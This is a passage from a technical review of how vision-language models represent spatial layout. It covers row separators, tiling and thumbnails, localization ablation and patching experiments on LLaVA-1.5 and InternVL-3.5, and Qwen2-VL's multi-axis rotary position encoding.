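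*Intern Lumina U2* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a diffusion language model that still uses row separators. The model fills in masked tokens in parallel instead of writing strictly from left to right. It keeps the one-dimensional RoPE of the language model it started from, to preserve what that model had learned about position, and marks the layout with separators. With one separator per row, a 256×256-pixel image takes 16 × 17 = 272 positions and a 1,024×1,024 image takes 64 × 65 = 4,160. The tokens of an input image can attend to each other in both directions, so tokens in the first row can use all the separators, which they could not do in a causal model.

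The same model also accepts 3D objects. For these, the sequence contains only the occupied cells of the 3D grid, with a separator after each row that has at least one. Because the sequence omits empty cells and empty rows, counting separators no longer gives a cell's exact location, as it does in an image, where every row is complete.

### What happens without separators

Dong and colleagues found that the newline token helped only slightly when images were limited to nine tiles. With the full training scheme, which mixes limits of 25 and 55 tiles, the model without newline tokens did notably worse on text-reading tasks. Dong and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to handle a small range of image shapes without newline tokens, but not a large one.

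The number of possible layouts supports this explanation. A limit of nine tiles allows 23 combinations of tile rows and columns, and a limit of 55 allows 231. Many of the 231 are long, narrow strips that few real images need, so the practical difference is smaller. The CLIP encoder's position vectors also start again in each tile, so a model could in principle use the repeating pattern to find the tile borders and, from them, the width of the grid.

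The ablation appears to compare models trained with and without newline tokens. If so, it shows that separators help a model learn to read varied layouts, but not that the trained model uses them to locate an object. Separators can also add as many as several hundred tokens to a large image, and the model may use these for something other than layout. A control with the same number of extra tokens in uninformative places would help rule this out.

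Another result from the same paper suggests that grid size still affects performance when a model uses separators. Dong and colleagues gave their models more tiles at test time than in training. The model trained with at most nine tiles improved from 50.5 to 58.6 on questions about infographics when the limit rose to sixteen, but fell from 78.2 to 75.8 on questions about charts. Chart scores also fell by about one point in both of the other models they tested this way. Dong and colleagues suspect that the new resolution made the structure of the charts harder for the models to interpret.

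This evidence dates from 2024 and concerns one model family. A more direct test would keep a trained model's visual tokens unchanged and move only the separators, so that 12 rows of 12 become 9 rows of 16. If the model's answers about "above" and "below" changed to fit the new layout, the separators would be causing those answers. Attention knockout would be less disruptive, because blocking attention to the separators leaves all position numbers unchanged. The section on Gemma 3, Qwen and Pixtral covers patching experiments in a model with row separators, and the section before it discusses how LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 find row boundaries without them.

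### Delimiters between whole images

Researchers have studied image delimiters, a related kind of marker, more closely. Many VLMs place these special tokens before and after each image, and they matter most when a prompt contains several images. In *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding Through Delimiter Token Scaling*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) removed the delimiters and examined the attention between visual tokens. Attention had formed a clear block for each image, but without delimiters the blocks disappeared and accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points. Replacing the delimiters with other special tokens had a similar effect, so an extra token at the border is not enough by itself.

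Lee and colleagues explain the effect by splitting the output of attention into two parts. For a token q,

output(q) = Σ_d p(q, d) v_d + Σ_j p(q, j) v_j,

where d runs over the delimiters and j over all other tokens that q can attend to, p is the attention weight, and v is the vector that the attended token passes on. Tokens of the third image give most of their delimiter attention to the third delimiter, so they all receive nearly the same added vector. In one example, this contribution was about 15 times as large as that of the second delimiter and 30 times as large as that of the first. The shared vector works like a tag for the image.

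To strengthen the tag, Lee and colleagues multiplied the delimiters' internal vectors by a factor greater than one. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, attention from the third image to each of the first two fell by about half, while attention within the third image hardly changed. The model's score on Mantis, a benchmark of questions about several images, rose from 59.91 to 63.13. Most of the other models also improved on most benchmarks, though often by less than a point.

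Row separators might tag rows in a similar way, but these results don't establish it. Qwen2.5-VL has no row separators, so the experiment didn't test the layout inside an image. Lee and colleagues also wanted less attention between images, whereas a model that reads a table has to connect each cell with the one above it. Finally, an image's opening delimiter comes before all of its tokens, but a row separator comes after its row, so in a causal model it could only tag the rows that follow.

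### Neighbours on opposite sides of a tile border

Some tiled models flatten each tile separately instead of first joining the tiles into one grid. For example, an image might have four tiles of 16×16 tokens in a 2×2 layout, with each tile's tokens placed directly after those of the previous tile. If tiles are numbered in reading order, the token in row r and column c of tile k has position 256k + 16r + c, counting from zero throughout.

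At the border between the two upper tiles, the last token in row r of the left tile has position 16r + 15, and its right-hand neighbour has position 256 + 16r, which is 241 positions later. At the border below the upper left tile, the bottom token in column c has position 240 + c, and its lower neighbour has position 512 + c, which is 272 positions later. The table compares this order with a joined 32×32 grid.

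| Neighbours | One tile after another | Joined grid | Joined grid with separators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, same tile | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Side by side, across a border | 241 | 1 | 1 |
| One above the other, same tile | 16 | 32 | 33 |
| One above the other, across a border | 272 | 32 | 33 |

Only 32 of the 992 pairs of horizontal neighbours lie across a border, and the same is true of vertical neighbours. But objects usually cover more than two tokens. An 8-by-8-token object placed at random in this grid crosses at least one border 48% of the time.

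Fixed offsets can also lead to the wrong token. Within a tile, the token 16 positions later is directly below, but from the bottom row of the upper left tile, the same offset leads to the top row of the upper right tile. A head that relies on this offset would connect the middle of the image with its top edge unless another signal corrected it.

The 144-token problem also arises with the order of the tiles. Four tiles can form a square, a row or a column, and all three layouts contain 1,024 tile tokens. The encoder's position vectors don't distinguish these layouts because they are the same in every tile. A thumbnail can help because its content shows how the tiles fit together. Enlarging an image can also change the number of tiles and move their borders, and a later section examines how this affects the answers.

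Joining the grids, as LLaVA-NeXT and InternLM-XComposer2-4KHD do, makes neighbours close again in the sequence, but the encoder has still processed each tile alone.

### Counting with and without tiles

In *MOAT*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether tiling makes counting harder. They asked models how many Mahjong pieces a player held, first with photographs of the whole table and then with crops that showed only the pieces to count. Finally, they shrank the crops to fit into one encoder tile, which they assumed to be 384×384 pixels for the Gemini models and 512×512 for the GPT models. The last column of the table gives the average error in the number of pieces.

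| Model | Whole photograph | Crop, several tiles | Crop, one tile | Average error, several tiles → one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 50% | 60% | 0.80 → 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 17% | 52% | 70% | 0.75 → 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 45% | 48% | 0.91 → 1.01 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 39% | 47% | 0.79 → 0.79 |

All four models gave more correct answers with one tile, although the images were smaller and less detailed. The effect was clearest in Gemini 2.0 Pro. GPT-4o gained three points, but its average error went up. Cropping helped all four models much more than using one tile did, so their main difficulty was finding the right pieces.

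Ye and colleagues blame part of the failure on tile borders that cut through objects. This is plausible, but shrinking the image also changes the number of tokens and may remove a thumbnail that shows every piece a second time. A model could count a piece twice because of the border or because of the duplicate. The models are also closed, so outsiders can't check how they divide an image. Avoiding tiles isn't enough for good counting either, since QwenVL Max doesn't use them and answered correctly for only 30% of the crops.

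### When a cut between patches helps

The encoder processes each tile in a separate run, so its attention can pass information across the boundary between two patches in the same tile, but not across a tile border.

In *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) moved short numbers across patch boundaries in small steps and asked five open models to read them. The numbers had three digits, or six for Fuyu-8B, which uses larger patches. With vertical boundaries, which separate left from right, every model except Fuyu-8B did worst when the number lay entirely inside one patch. Accuracy varied by about 10 points even for Qwen-VL-Chat, which read almost all the numbers correctly. A number that covers two patches gets two vectors instead of one, which may leave more room for its details.

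With horizontal cuts, only LLaVA-1.5 did clearly better at the boundary. Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. A horizontal cut splits every digit, while a vertical cut splits at most one. The two halves also end up further apart when the grid becomes a sequence.

The second explanation fits the models poorly. In LLaVA-1.5, the upper and lower halves are 24 positions apart in the language model's input, yet it is the one that benefited. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL-Chat did not benefit, but their connectors condense the patches into a fixed number of vectors, so the language model never receives the patches row by row. Damage to the digits' shapes seems the better explanation, although it doesn't account for LLaVA-1.5 either.

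Cuts at tile borders may still be harmful despite these results, because the encoder cannot relate the two halves of a number split there. A similar test of tile borders would need to control for location, which can change the score on its own. When Zhang and colleagues placed numbers at different points in the image, Qwen-VL-Chat's score varied by up to 58 points. To tell whether a border caused a drop, researchers would need to compare the score with the one at the same place in an image that fits into a single tile.

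## LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5: the same localization experiments with and without tiles

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) ran the same experiments on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 to find out which visual tokens, layers and attention heads each model uses to find an object. LLaVA-1.5 receives a photograph once, on a fixed grid, while InternVL-3.5 receives it as tiles and a thumbnail. They tested the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 (here LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-13B) and the 8B version of InternVL-3.5.

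To save computation, the experiments used at most six tiles per image for InternVL. A 640×480-pixel photograph is then split into three columns and two rows of tiles, the permitted layout closest to its shape. At 256 tokens per tile, the photograph takes up 1,536 tile tokens plus 256 thumbnail tokens, compared with 576 tokens in LLaVA. Each thumbnail token covers 40×30 pixels of the photograph, each tile token about 13×15, and each LLaVA token about 27×27.

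### Dataset, tasks and scoring

The images come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. Schaumlöffel and colleagues corrected faulty outlines and dropped objects that covered less than 0.4% or more than 60% of the image. They also dropped any object that shared its image with another of the same category. This left 6,403 objects in 3,560 images.

A model can sometimes guess an object from its surroundings, such as a keyboard from a desk and a monitor. To exclude such guesses, the researchers erased each object and filled the gap with plausible background. They kept only the objects that all three models identified in the original photograph and missed once they were erased, which left 2,248 objects in 1,720 images.

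In the localization task, the prompt asks for the bounding box of a named object, the smallest rectangle that contains it. The score uses intersection over union (IoU), which compares the predicted box with the correct one:

IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by at least one of them.

The researchers counted how often the IoU exceeded 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and averaged the three success rates. If the correct box is eight tokens wide and eight high, a predicted box of the same size but one token too far right has an IoU of 56/72 = 0.78 and passes two of the three thresholds. A box two tokens too far right has an IoU of 48/80 = 0.6 and passes only one. A score of 33% can therefore mean that every box is roughly right and none is precise, or that a third of the boxes are nearly perfect and the rest fail all three thresholds.

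In the classification task, the model lists all objects in the image, choosing from COCO's categories, and an answer is correct if it includes the target object. The researchers preferred this to a yes-or-no question because it produced fewer false alarms. With the object erased, the models still answered "yes" in 56–70% of cases, but listed the object in 27–45%.

### Removing the object's tokens

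Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed a token by replacing it at the language model's input with an average visual token, computed over many unrelated photographs. They counted every token that the object's outline touched as part of the object. On average, the object covered 8% of the tokens in LLaVA, and 13% of the thumbnail tokens and 10% of the tile tokens in InternVL. Each cell in the table gives the localization score, then the classification score, in percent.

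| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | InternVL-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 / 58.1 | 47.0 / 65.3 | 72.6 / 83.3 |
| Object | 5.9 / 19.4 | 7.4 / 31.4 | 11.3 / 33.2 |
| Object and a ring of tokens around it | 0.7 / 11.3 | 0.6 / 15.1 | 3.8 / 23.7 |
| Object except its outermost ring | 31.7 / 55.3 | 43.7 / 65.5 | 72.4 / 81.9 |
| Highest attribution (8% in LLaVA, 16% in InternVL) | 15.8 / 44.0 | 13.1 / 49.2 | 16.2 / 71.0 |
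| Random (same shares) | 35.1 / 56.6 | 45.3 / 63.9 | 70.5 / 83.0 |
| Register tokens | 35.1 / 59.5 | 46.5 / 65.0 | 72.6 / 83.4 |

Without the object's tokens, LLaVA-7B lost 83% of its localization score, and the other two models lost 84%. Removing random tokens did little harm, so general damage to the input cannot explain these losses. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) had found that removing an object's tokens lowered LLaVA's accuracy at identifying it by over 70%. This result extends their work to a model with tiles, where the effect is almost the same.

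Replacing only an object's interior tokens had little effect, which suggests that its outermost tokens are nearly enough to place the box. But the encoder has already passed information between patches, so the outer tokens may also contain information about the interior. A very small object may have no interior tokens, so this test would replace nothing.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also removed the tokens that an attribution method rated most important. The method, integrated gradients, moves the input in small steps from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x and adds up how strongly the output F responds to each token i along the way:

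IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

For classification, F was the score of the correct class, and for localization it was based on the box coordinates. Replacing the top-rated 1% of tokens lowered localization by 3.8 points in LLaVA-7B and by 10.2 in InternVL, so the top-rated tokens do matter. But replacing a similar number of tokens selected by the object's outline lowered performance more. The gap was widest for classification in InternVL, which scored 71.0% without its top-rated tokens and 33.2% without the object's tokens.

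A likely reason is that several tokens of an object carry enough information to name it, so the model can do without some of them. In InternVL, the top-rated tokens might also come mainly from one copy of the object, so removing them would leave the other copy largely intact. The paper does not report how these tokens were divided between the thumbnail and the tiles.

The researchers repeated the test on Pascal VOC, another set of photographs. InternVL's localization score was 26.4% without the object's tokens and 27.0% without the tokens the attribution map rated highest, so the advantage of using the object's outline had almost disappeared. For classification, the advantage remained large, with scores of 52.9% without the object's tokens and 89.3% without the top-rated ones. An attribution map can therefore be a good guide to the tokens a model uses to locate an object but a poor guide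 to those it uses to name it, even in the same model and on the same images.

Register tokens have unusually long vectors, and some researchers think encoders use them to store information about the whole image. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed all tokens whose vector length was more than two standard deviations above the mean, localization changed by at most 0.5 points. This agrees with the finding from LLaVA-1.5, described earlier, that background tokens which attract much attention in the encoder help more with the overall scene than with individual objects.

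### Thumbnail and tiles tested separately

In InternVL, the researchers also removed the object's tokens from only the thumbnail or only the tiles. This gives the four cases needed to test whether the model can use either copy when the other is missing.

| Object's tokens present in | Localization | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail and tiles | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| Thumbnail only | 62.9 | 76.7 |
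| Tiles only | 36.2 | 73.8 |
| Neither | 11.3 | 33.2 |

Either copy of an object, in the thumbnail or in the tiles, is nearly enough for naming it, but the thumbnail copy matters much more for placing a box. Removing the object from the thumbnail lowers the box-placement score by 36.4 points, compared with 9.7 points for removing it from the tiles. This is despite the object covering far fewer tokens in the thumbnail, about 36 compared with about 170 in the tiles when there are six tiles.

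The classification scores reported by Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that the two views are redundant, although they conclude that the views work in synergy. The separate losses are 9.5 and 6.6 points and the joint loss is 50.1, close to the pattern expected if the views were interchangeable copies. Localization shows some of the same pattern, with a joint loss of 61.4 points against 46.1 for the two separate losses combined.

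The results also differ greatly between small and large objects, which the averages don't show. The paper follows COCO in calling an object small if its area is below 32×32 pixels and large if it is above 96×96. The figures below are changes in localization, but it is unclear whether they are percentage points or shares of the original score.

| Object's tokens removed from | Small objects | Large objects |
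|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail | −64.8% | −26.1% |
| Tiles | −54.3% | +6.5% |

The thumbnail carries most of the spatial information only for large objects. For small objects, the tiles are almost as important. In a 640×480 photograph, a 32-pixel object is narrower than one thumbnail token but more than two tile tokens wide, so the tiles can locate its edges much more precisely.

The thumbnail's advantage may come partly from its grid covering the whole photograph. A thumbnail token's row and column give its position in the image, whereas a tile token's position also depends on which tile it belongs to.

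The thumbnail's advantage may also come partly from its place in the sequence. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024) reports that InternVL 2.0 and 2.5 put the thumbnail after the tiles, and InternVL (2025), the developers' report on version 3.5, states that the model keeps this tiling strategy. LLaVA-NeXT puts the thumbnail first. In InternVL, the thumbnail tokens can therefore take in detail from the tile tokens, and they are also closest to the question. Moving the thumbnail to the front would show how much of its advantage comes from its position, although a model trained on one order may do badly on the other.

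The two views then contradict each other, as they do after edits to a single copy in LLaVA-NeXT, and this conflict may cause part of the 36.4-point loss.

### Enlarging an object and shuffling its tokens

Schaumlöffel and colleagues next enlarged objects without editing the photograph, by copying randomly chosen tokens from an object into a ring around it, one or two tokens wide. A token from a dog's eye might end up below its mouth. In all three models, the predicted box grew to match. With a one-token ring, the predicted boxes best fitted the correct box enlarged by one token, and with a two-token ring, they best fitted it enlarged by two.

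They call this containerization, meaning that the object's tokens together mark out an area and the model draws the box around it. The box evidently depends on where the tokens stand in the sequence. A copied token keeps whatever information the encoder gave it about its original location, so if the model relied only on that information, copying tokens outwards should not have enlarged the box.

If localization depended only on the area an object covers, shuffling the tokens inside that area should not lower the localization score. The table gives the scores after two kinds of shuffling.

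| Shuffled tokens | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | InternVL-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Within the object | 35.3 | 45.2 | 37.7 |
| Whole image | 1.9 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

The prediction holds for LLaVA but fails for InternVL, which lost 34.9 points, almost half its score. The paper nevertheless describes the drop as slight and concludes that the arrangement of tokens inside an object is largely irrelevant to the box. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the InternVL result.

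The shuffle may have lowered the score by mixing the thumbnail's tokens with those of the tiles, though the paper doesn't say whether it mixed them. If all of an object's tokens went into one pool, about 83% of its thumbnail positions would receive tile tokens, because tile tokens make up about that share of the pool. This could explain the loss if a tile token in a thumbnail position is useless for placing the box. The score after shuffling, 37.7%, is also close to the 36.2% that InternVL reached without the object's thumbnail tokens, although that may be a coincidence.

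Another explanation doesn't require mixing. Tokens at the edge of an object show part of the object and part of the background, which can help the model locate the edge within the token. Shuffling moves these tokens into the interior and destroys that detail. InternVL has more precision to lose than LLaVA. Its original score of 72.6% is only possible if at least 18% of its boxes pass the strictest threshold, whereas LLaVA-7B could reach 35.3% with mostly approximate boxes. After shuffling, InternVL scores about as well as LLaVA-7B does normally, as one would expect if shuffling preserved the rough area but not the exact edges. LLaVA-13B fits this explanation less well, because it started 12 points above LLaVA-7B and lost only 1.8.

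Two simple checks would help decide between these explanations. Shuffling the thumbnail tokens separately from the tile tokens would rule out mixing between the two, and reporting results at each of the three thresholds would show whether mainly the precise boxes disappeared.

Shuffling the whole image hardly affected classification. LLaVA-7B improved by 4.3 points, while InternVL lost 2.1. A benchmark that mostly requires recognizing objects may therefore not show whether a model uses token order. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, cite a related result for LLaVA-1.5. Shuffling its visual tokens barely changed accuracy on CV-Bench, a common benchmark with spatial questions, but sharply lowered it on synthetic images whose content gave no clues to the answer.

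### Position, corners and row boundaries

To find out where each model holds position, Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained linear probes on 50,000 photographs to predict a token's row and column in the grid. In both encoders, position was readable in the early layers and largely gone by the last ones. In the language models it was hard to read at first, then became much clearer, with a peak at layer 12 in LLaVA-7B, layer 13 in LLaVA-13B and layer 7 in InternVL. (A caption in the appendix swaps the two LLaVA values.)

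After the connector, the probes could still identify the four corners of the grid well. In LLaVA's sequence, counted from zero, these are tokens 0, 23, 552 and 575. The two upper corners are enough to work out the layout, because a first row that runs from token 0 to token 23 has 24 tokens, and the row length fixes the row and column of every other token.

In deeper layers of the language model, the probes predicted the positions of tokens near the ends of rows more accurately than those of other tokens. Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer that the model uses the corners as reference points and detects where each row ends without needing a separator.

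This hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiments don't test it directly. LLaVA's grid is always 24 columns wide and each InternVL tile is always 16, so both models could have learned these widths during training instead of inferring them from the image. Each InternVL tile would also have its own four corners, which could mark where the tile begins and ends but not how the tiles are arranged. Replacing the corner tokens and measuring the effect on the boxes would show whether the model depends on them.

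Other uninformative parts of the image may also help with location. LLaVA pads photographs to a square, and blocking attention to both the padding and the object lowered localization further than blocking attention to the object alone. The padding contains none of the photograph but shows where its edges are.

The paper concludes that the language model reconstructs position rather than taking it from the encoder, while *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that the encoder is the main source (discussed later). A weak probe result at the encoder's output can't settle this disagreement, because the probes had to predict the exact row or column. Vectors that lack the detail for that may still distinguish the left half of an image from the right.

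### Layers and heads

The researchers used attention knockout to block all tokens after the image from attending to the object's tokens, four layers at a time. LLaVA's scores fell most when the block was in early to middle layers, and InternVL's when it was in middle to late layers.

To identify individual heads, they used activation patching on 50 pairs of images, one with the object and one with the object erased. They copied a single head's output at the prompt tokens from the first run into the second and measured how much closer the model came to the correct answer. Their measure is the mediation fraction:

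MF = (P_erased − P_patched) / (P_erased − P_original),

where P is the perplexity of the correct answer, which is lower when the model finds that answer more likely. If erasing an object raises the perplexity from 3 to 9 and patching one head brings it down to 6, that head has an MF of 0.5.

Only a few heads had a large effect. They were mostly in layers 11–16 in LLaVA and layers 16–22 in InternVL. InternVL has more layers, which could explain part of this difference, so the table converts layers into relative depth. The table also includes Qwen2.5-VL, a model with native dynamic resolution. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it together with LLaVA using nearly the same methods.

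| Model | Layers | Position probe peaks at | Main causal heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 32 | 12 (38%) | 11–16 (34–50%) |
| LLaVA-13B | 40 | 13 (33%) | 11–16 (28–40%) |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 36 | 7 (19%) | 16–22 (44–61%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 10 (36%) | 16–20 (57–71%) |

The midpoints of the ranges for LLaVA-7B and InternVL are layers 13.5 and 19, a gap of 5.5 layers. Layer 13.5 of LLaVA-7B's 32 layers corresponds to layer 15.2 of InternVL's 36, so the difference in total depth accounts for 1.7 layers of the gap and leaves 3.8 unexplained. But relative depth may not be the right scale, because the causal heads occupy the same layers in both sizes of LLaVA, although the larger one has eight more layers.

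Qwen2.5-VL has neither tiles nor a thumbnail, yet its causal heads are also in late layers. The table gives its range for questions about how two objects relate, because the effects for bounding boxes were weaker and more scattered. Knockout affected its bounding boxes most in layers 16–23, which are also late. Late processing therefore does not require tiling. InternVL-3.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B both use language models from the Qwen family, which could explain the similarity equally well.

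The models also differ in where position is easiest to read with a probe, relative to the causal heads. In LLaVA-7B, the probe peaks at layer 12, within the range of the causal heads. In InternVL, it peaks nine layers before the first of the main heads. Using the probe's peak to choose a layer for an intervention would therefore work well in LLaVA but would probably miss the important heads in InternVL.

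Schaumlöffel and colleagues propose that the models first identify an object and then locate it, because disabling the heads most important for classification also harmed localization. They consider the two sets of heads largely distinct, since the top ten for each task have only two heads in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL. But the top fifty have 20 in common in LLaVA-7B, 15 in LLaVA-13B and 18 in InternVL, compared with about two by chance. Disabling the classification heads therefore also disables many localization heads, which could harm localization even if the models don't identify objects first. A better test would be to disable only the classification heads that aren't also important for localization.

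Findings about bounding boxes may not apply to questions about spatial relations, even within a single model. When Liu and colleagues removed an object's tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, the localization score for that object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but accuracy on questions such as whether it was to the left of another object fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%.

### Other differences between the two models

The image scheme is only one of many things that separate LLaVA-1.5 from InternVL-3.5.

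| | LLaVA-7B | InternVL-3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | InternViT-300M, 448-pixel input |
| Fitting the image | padding to a square | resizing to the tile layout |
| Merging of patches | none | 2×2 |
| Visual tokens per image | 576 | 256 to 1,792 with at most six tiles |
| Language model | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
| Training | connector first, then instruction tuning | pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |

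Training may matter a great deal. Zhao and colleagues note that, from InternVL3 on, the developers started with a pretrained encoder and language model and trained them jointly on text and images. LLaVA-1.5's developers left its CLIP encoder unchanged and used far less data. InternVL's localization score is twice LLaVA-7B's, so some of the differences between their heads may arise simply because InternVL locates objects well and LLaVA-7B does so poorly.

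The two families also seem to differ when neither uses tiles. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) compared LLaVA-13B with the 14B version of InternVL-3.5, with tiling switched off. They showed each model an object in its normal scene and again on a plain grey background, and measured how similar the object's tokens were in the two cases. The similarity rose from layer to layer in LLaVA and fell in InternVL.

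Repeating the localization experiments on InternVL-3.5 with a limit of one tile would be the cleanest way to measure the effect of tiling. This limit also removes the thumbnail, so the same trained weights process a single 16×16 grid. If the causal heads stayed in layers 16–22, tiling could not be the reason they are there. The same experiment would show whether shuffling an object's tokens still halves InternVL's score when the input has no second copy of the object for those tokens to mix with.

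## Qwen2-VL: variable image size and three-part position indices

Qwen2-VL, from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives its language model the row and column of every visual token as part of the token's position, so the model doesn't have to recover the layout from a flat sequence. It uses neither tiles nor row separators. It is less clear how much of this information the model uses. Both the encoder and the language model receive position information, and some of the signal is very faint.

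### From pixels to visual tokens

Qwen2-VL merges 2×2 blocks of 14-pixel patches, so one visual token covers 28×28 pixels. The preprocessing software therefore rounds each side of the image to the nearest multiple of 28. The 1,200×900-pixel photograph from the earlier sections becomes 1,204×896 pixels, which changes its proportions by less than 1%. It yields 86×64 = 5,504 patches and 43×32 = 1,376 visual tokens, compared with 2,340 tokens in LLaVA-NeXT. The 200-pixel cup covers about 7×7 visual tokens and appears only once.

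The software also enforces a minimum and a maximum image size. When Wang and colleagues tested variable resolution, they allowed between 100 and 16,384 visual tokens per image. The same file can produce different token grids under different limits, so anyone reporting a spatial experiment should state those limits.

### A faint position signal in the encoder

In the two-dimensional RoPE that replaced the encoder's position table, half of the coordinate pairs in each query and key rotate according to the patch's column, and the other half according to its row. For a query patch at row r and column c and a key patch at row r′ and column c′, the attention score is

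Σᵢ |qᵢ| |kᵢ| cos(φᵢ + (c − c′)θᵢ) + Σⱼ |qⱼ| |kⱼ| cos(φⱼ + (r − r′)θⱼ),

where i runs over the column pairs and j over the row pairs. The formula works for a grid of any size, because it needs no stored vector for each location.

Encoders with a position table add location to the patch vectors themselves, whereas in an encoder that relies on RoPE alone, location affects only how patches attend to each other. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, projected the position tables of LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-2.5 onto a plane and found distinct rows and columns. If an image is completely blank, the position table in LLaVA-1.5 still makes its patches differ from the start, but in Qwen2-VL the patches enter the encoder's layers as identical vectors. Attention can only average these vectors, so they stay identical through every layer, and the resulting visual tokens contain no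 location.

In a photograph the patches differ, so attention can give them information about their relative positions. Li and colleagues worked through a simple case with two patches, A and B, in the same row and m columns apart. Take a single pair of column coordinates, with (q₀, q₁) as A's query and (k₀, k₁) as B's key. A's score for B is

a cos(mθ) − b sin(mθ) if A is on the left, and

a cos(mθ) + b sin(mθ) if A is on the right,

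where a = q₀k₀ + q₁k₁ and b = q₀k₁ − q₁k₀. Left and right differ only in the sign of the second term. The score determines how much of B's content A takes up, so the two cases push A's vector in opposite directions. A vertical shift changes the same weight through the other half of the coordinates. Telling "left" from "above" must therefore take more than one attention head, since a single weight can't encode both.

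Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B photographs in which one object is to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another, then subtracted one object's average vector from the other's. The difference vectors for left and right pointed in opposite directions, while those for front and behind lay along a separate axis. This pattern did not hold without two-dimensional RoPE.

Li and colleagues argue that the signal is easily masked. The sine is at most 1, and in the slowest pairs it differs by only about 0.01 between 50 patches to the left and 50 to the right. They also found that when one object was to the left or right of the other in Qwen2-VL-2B, the row coordinates contributed about 1.5 times as much to the attention between the two objects as the column coordinates did, although only the column coordinates distinguish left from right.

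Their remedy, RoPE scaling, speeds up the slow pairs:

θᵢ′ = θᵢ · (1 + α(2i/d)^p),

where d is the length of a head's vectors, α sets the strength of the change, and p concentrates it on the slowest pairs. Without any retraining, the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-2B on the two-object photographs rose from 53.2% to 58.3%, and that of the 7B model from 87.8% to 89.0%. On four sets of spatial questions about COCO and GQA images, the gains were between 0.1 and 1.6 points for both sizes.

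These gains suggest that a weak position signal causes some of the errors, but probably not most of them. Fine-tuning the 2B model on 60,000 GQA examples, without scaling, raised one of the COCO scores from 49.8% to 58.1%, while scaling alone raised it to only 50.2%. The fastest pairs also rotate by about 57° per patch, so the encoder has a strong signal for short distances. A useful control would be to scale only the row coordinates, which should help little with left-right questions if the weak-signal explanation is correct.

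### One position number becomes three

In the language model, M-RoPE gives a text token the same number for its time, height and width indices. If an image starts at index p, its visual token in row r and column c gets

(p, p + r, p + c).

The first text token after an image gets the largest index used so far, plus one. An 896×896-pixel image has a 32×32 token grid, so if its indices start at p, the largest is p + 31 and the next text token gets p + 32. One-dimensional numbering would give that token p + 1,024. For the 43×32 grid of the example photograph, the next text token gets p + 43 instead of p + 1,376.

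The table shows how far apart tokens are in the 32×32 case. Each entry is the second token's index minus the first's.

| From one token to another | One-dimensional RoPE | M-RoPE (time, height, width) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual token to its right-hand neighbour | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Visual token to the one below | 32 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Last token of a row to the first of the next | 1 | (0, 1, −31) |
| Upper left visual token to the next text token | 1,024 | (32, 32, 32) |
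| Lower right visual token to the next text token | 1 | (32, 1, 1) |

"Directly below" is now an offset of (0, 1, 0), whatever the image's width. This solves the problem of the icon and the banner, which produced the same number of tokens in different layouts. But the visual tokens still enter the language model row by row, and the causal mask still applies.

Text after the image gets a position beyond the lower right corner, with equal height and width indices, so its distance from the bottom row depends on the image's shape. In a square image, the bottom row and the right-hand column are equally close to the text. In the 43×32 photograph, the first text token after the image is one step from the right-hand column along the width axis but twelve steps from the bottom row along the height axis.

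### Why the width index had little effect

M-RoPE assigns each coordinate pair to one of the three axes. The attention score is

Σ_ℓ |q_ℓ| |k_ℓ| cos(φ_ℓ + θ_ℓ Δ_a(ℓ)),

where a(ℓ) is the axis for pair ℓ and Δ is the query's index minus the key's on that axis. Text tokens have three equal indices, so between them the formula reduces to ordinary RoPE.

Each head in Qwen2-VL's language model has 64 pairs of dimensions: 16 for time, 24 for height and 24 for width. *GIRAFFE* (2024) also gives this 2:3:3 ratio. The three axes take consecutive blocks from one series of rotation speeds, which runs from fast to slow. In the published configurations of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, the base of the series is 1,000,000, so the speed of pair ℓ is θ_ℓ = 1,000,000^(−2ℓ/128) per step.

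| Axis | Pairs | Fastest pair | Slowest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0–15 | 57° | 2.2° |
| Height | 16–39 | 1.8° | 0.013° |
| Width | 40–63 | 0.010° | 0.00007° |

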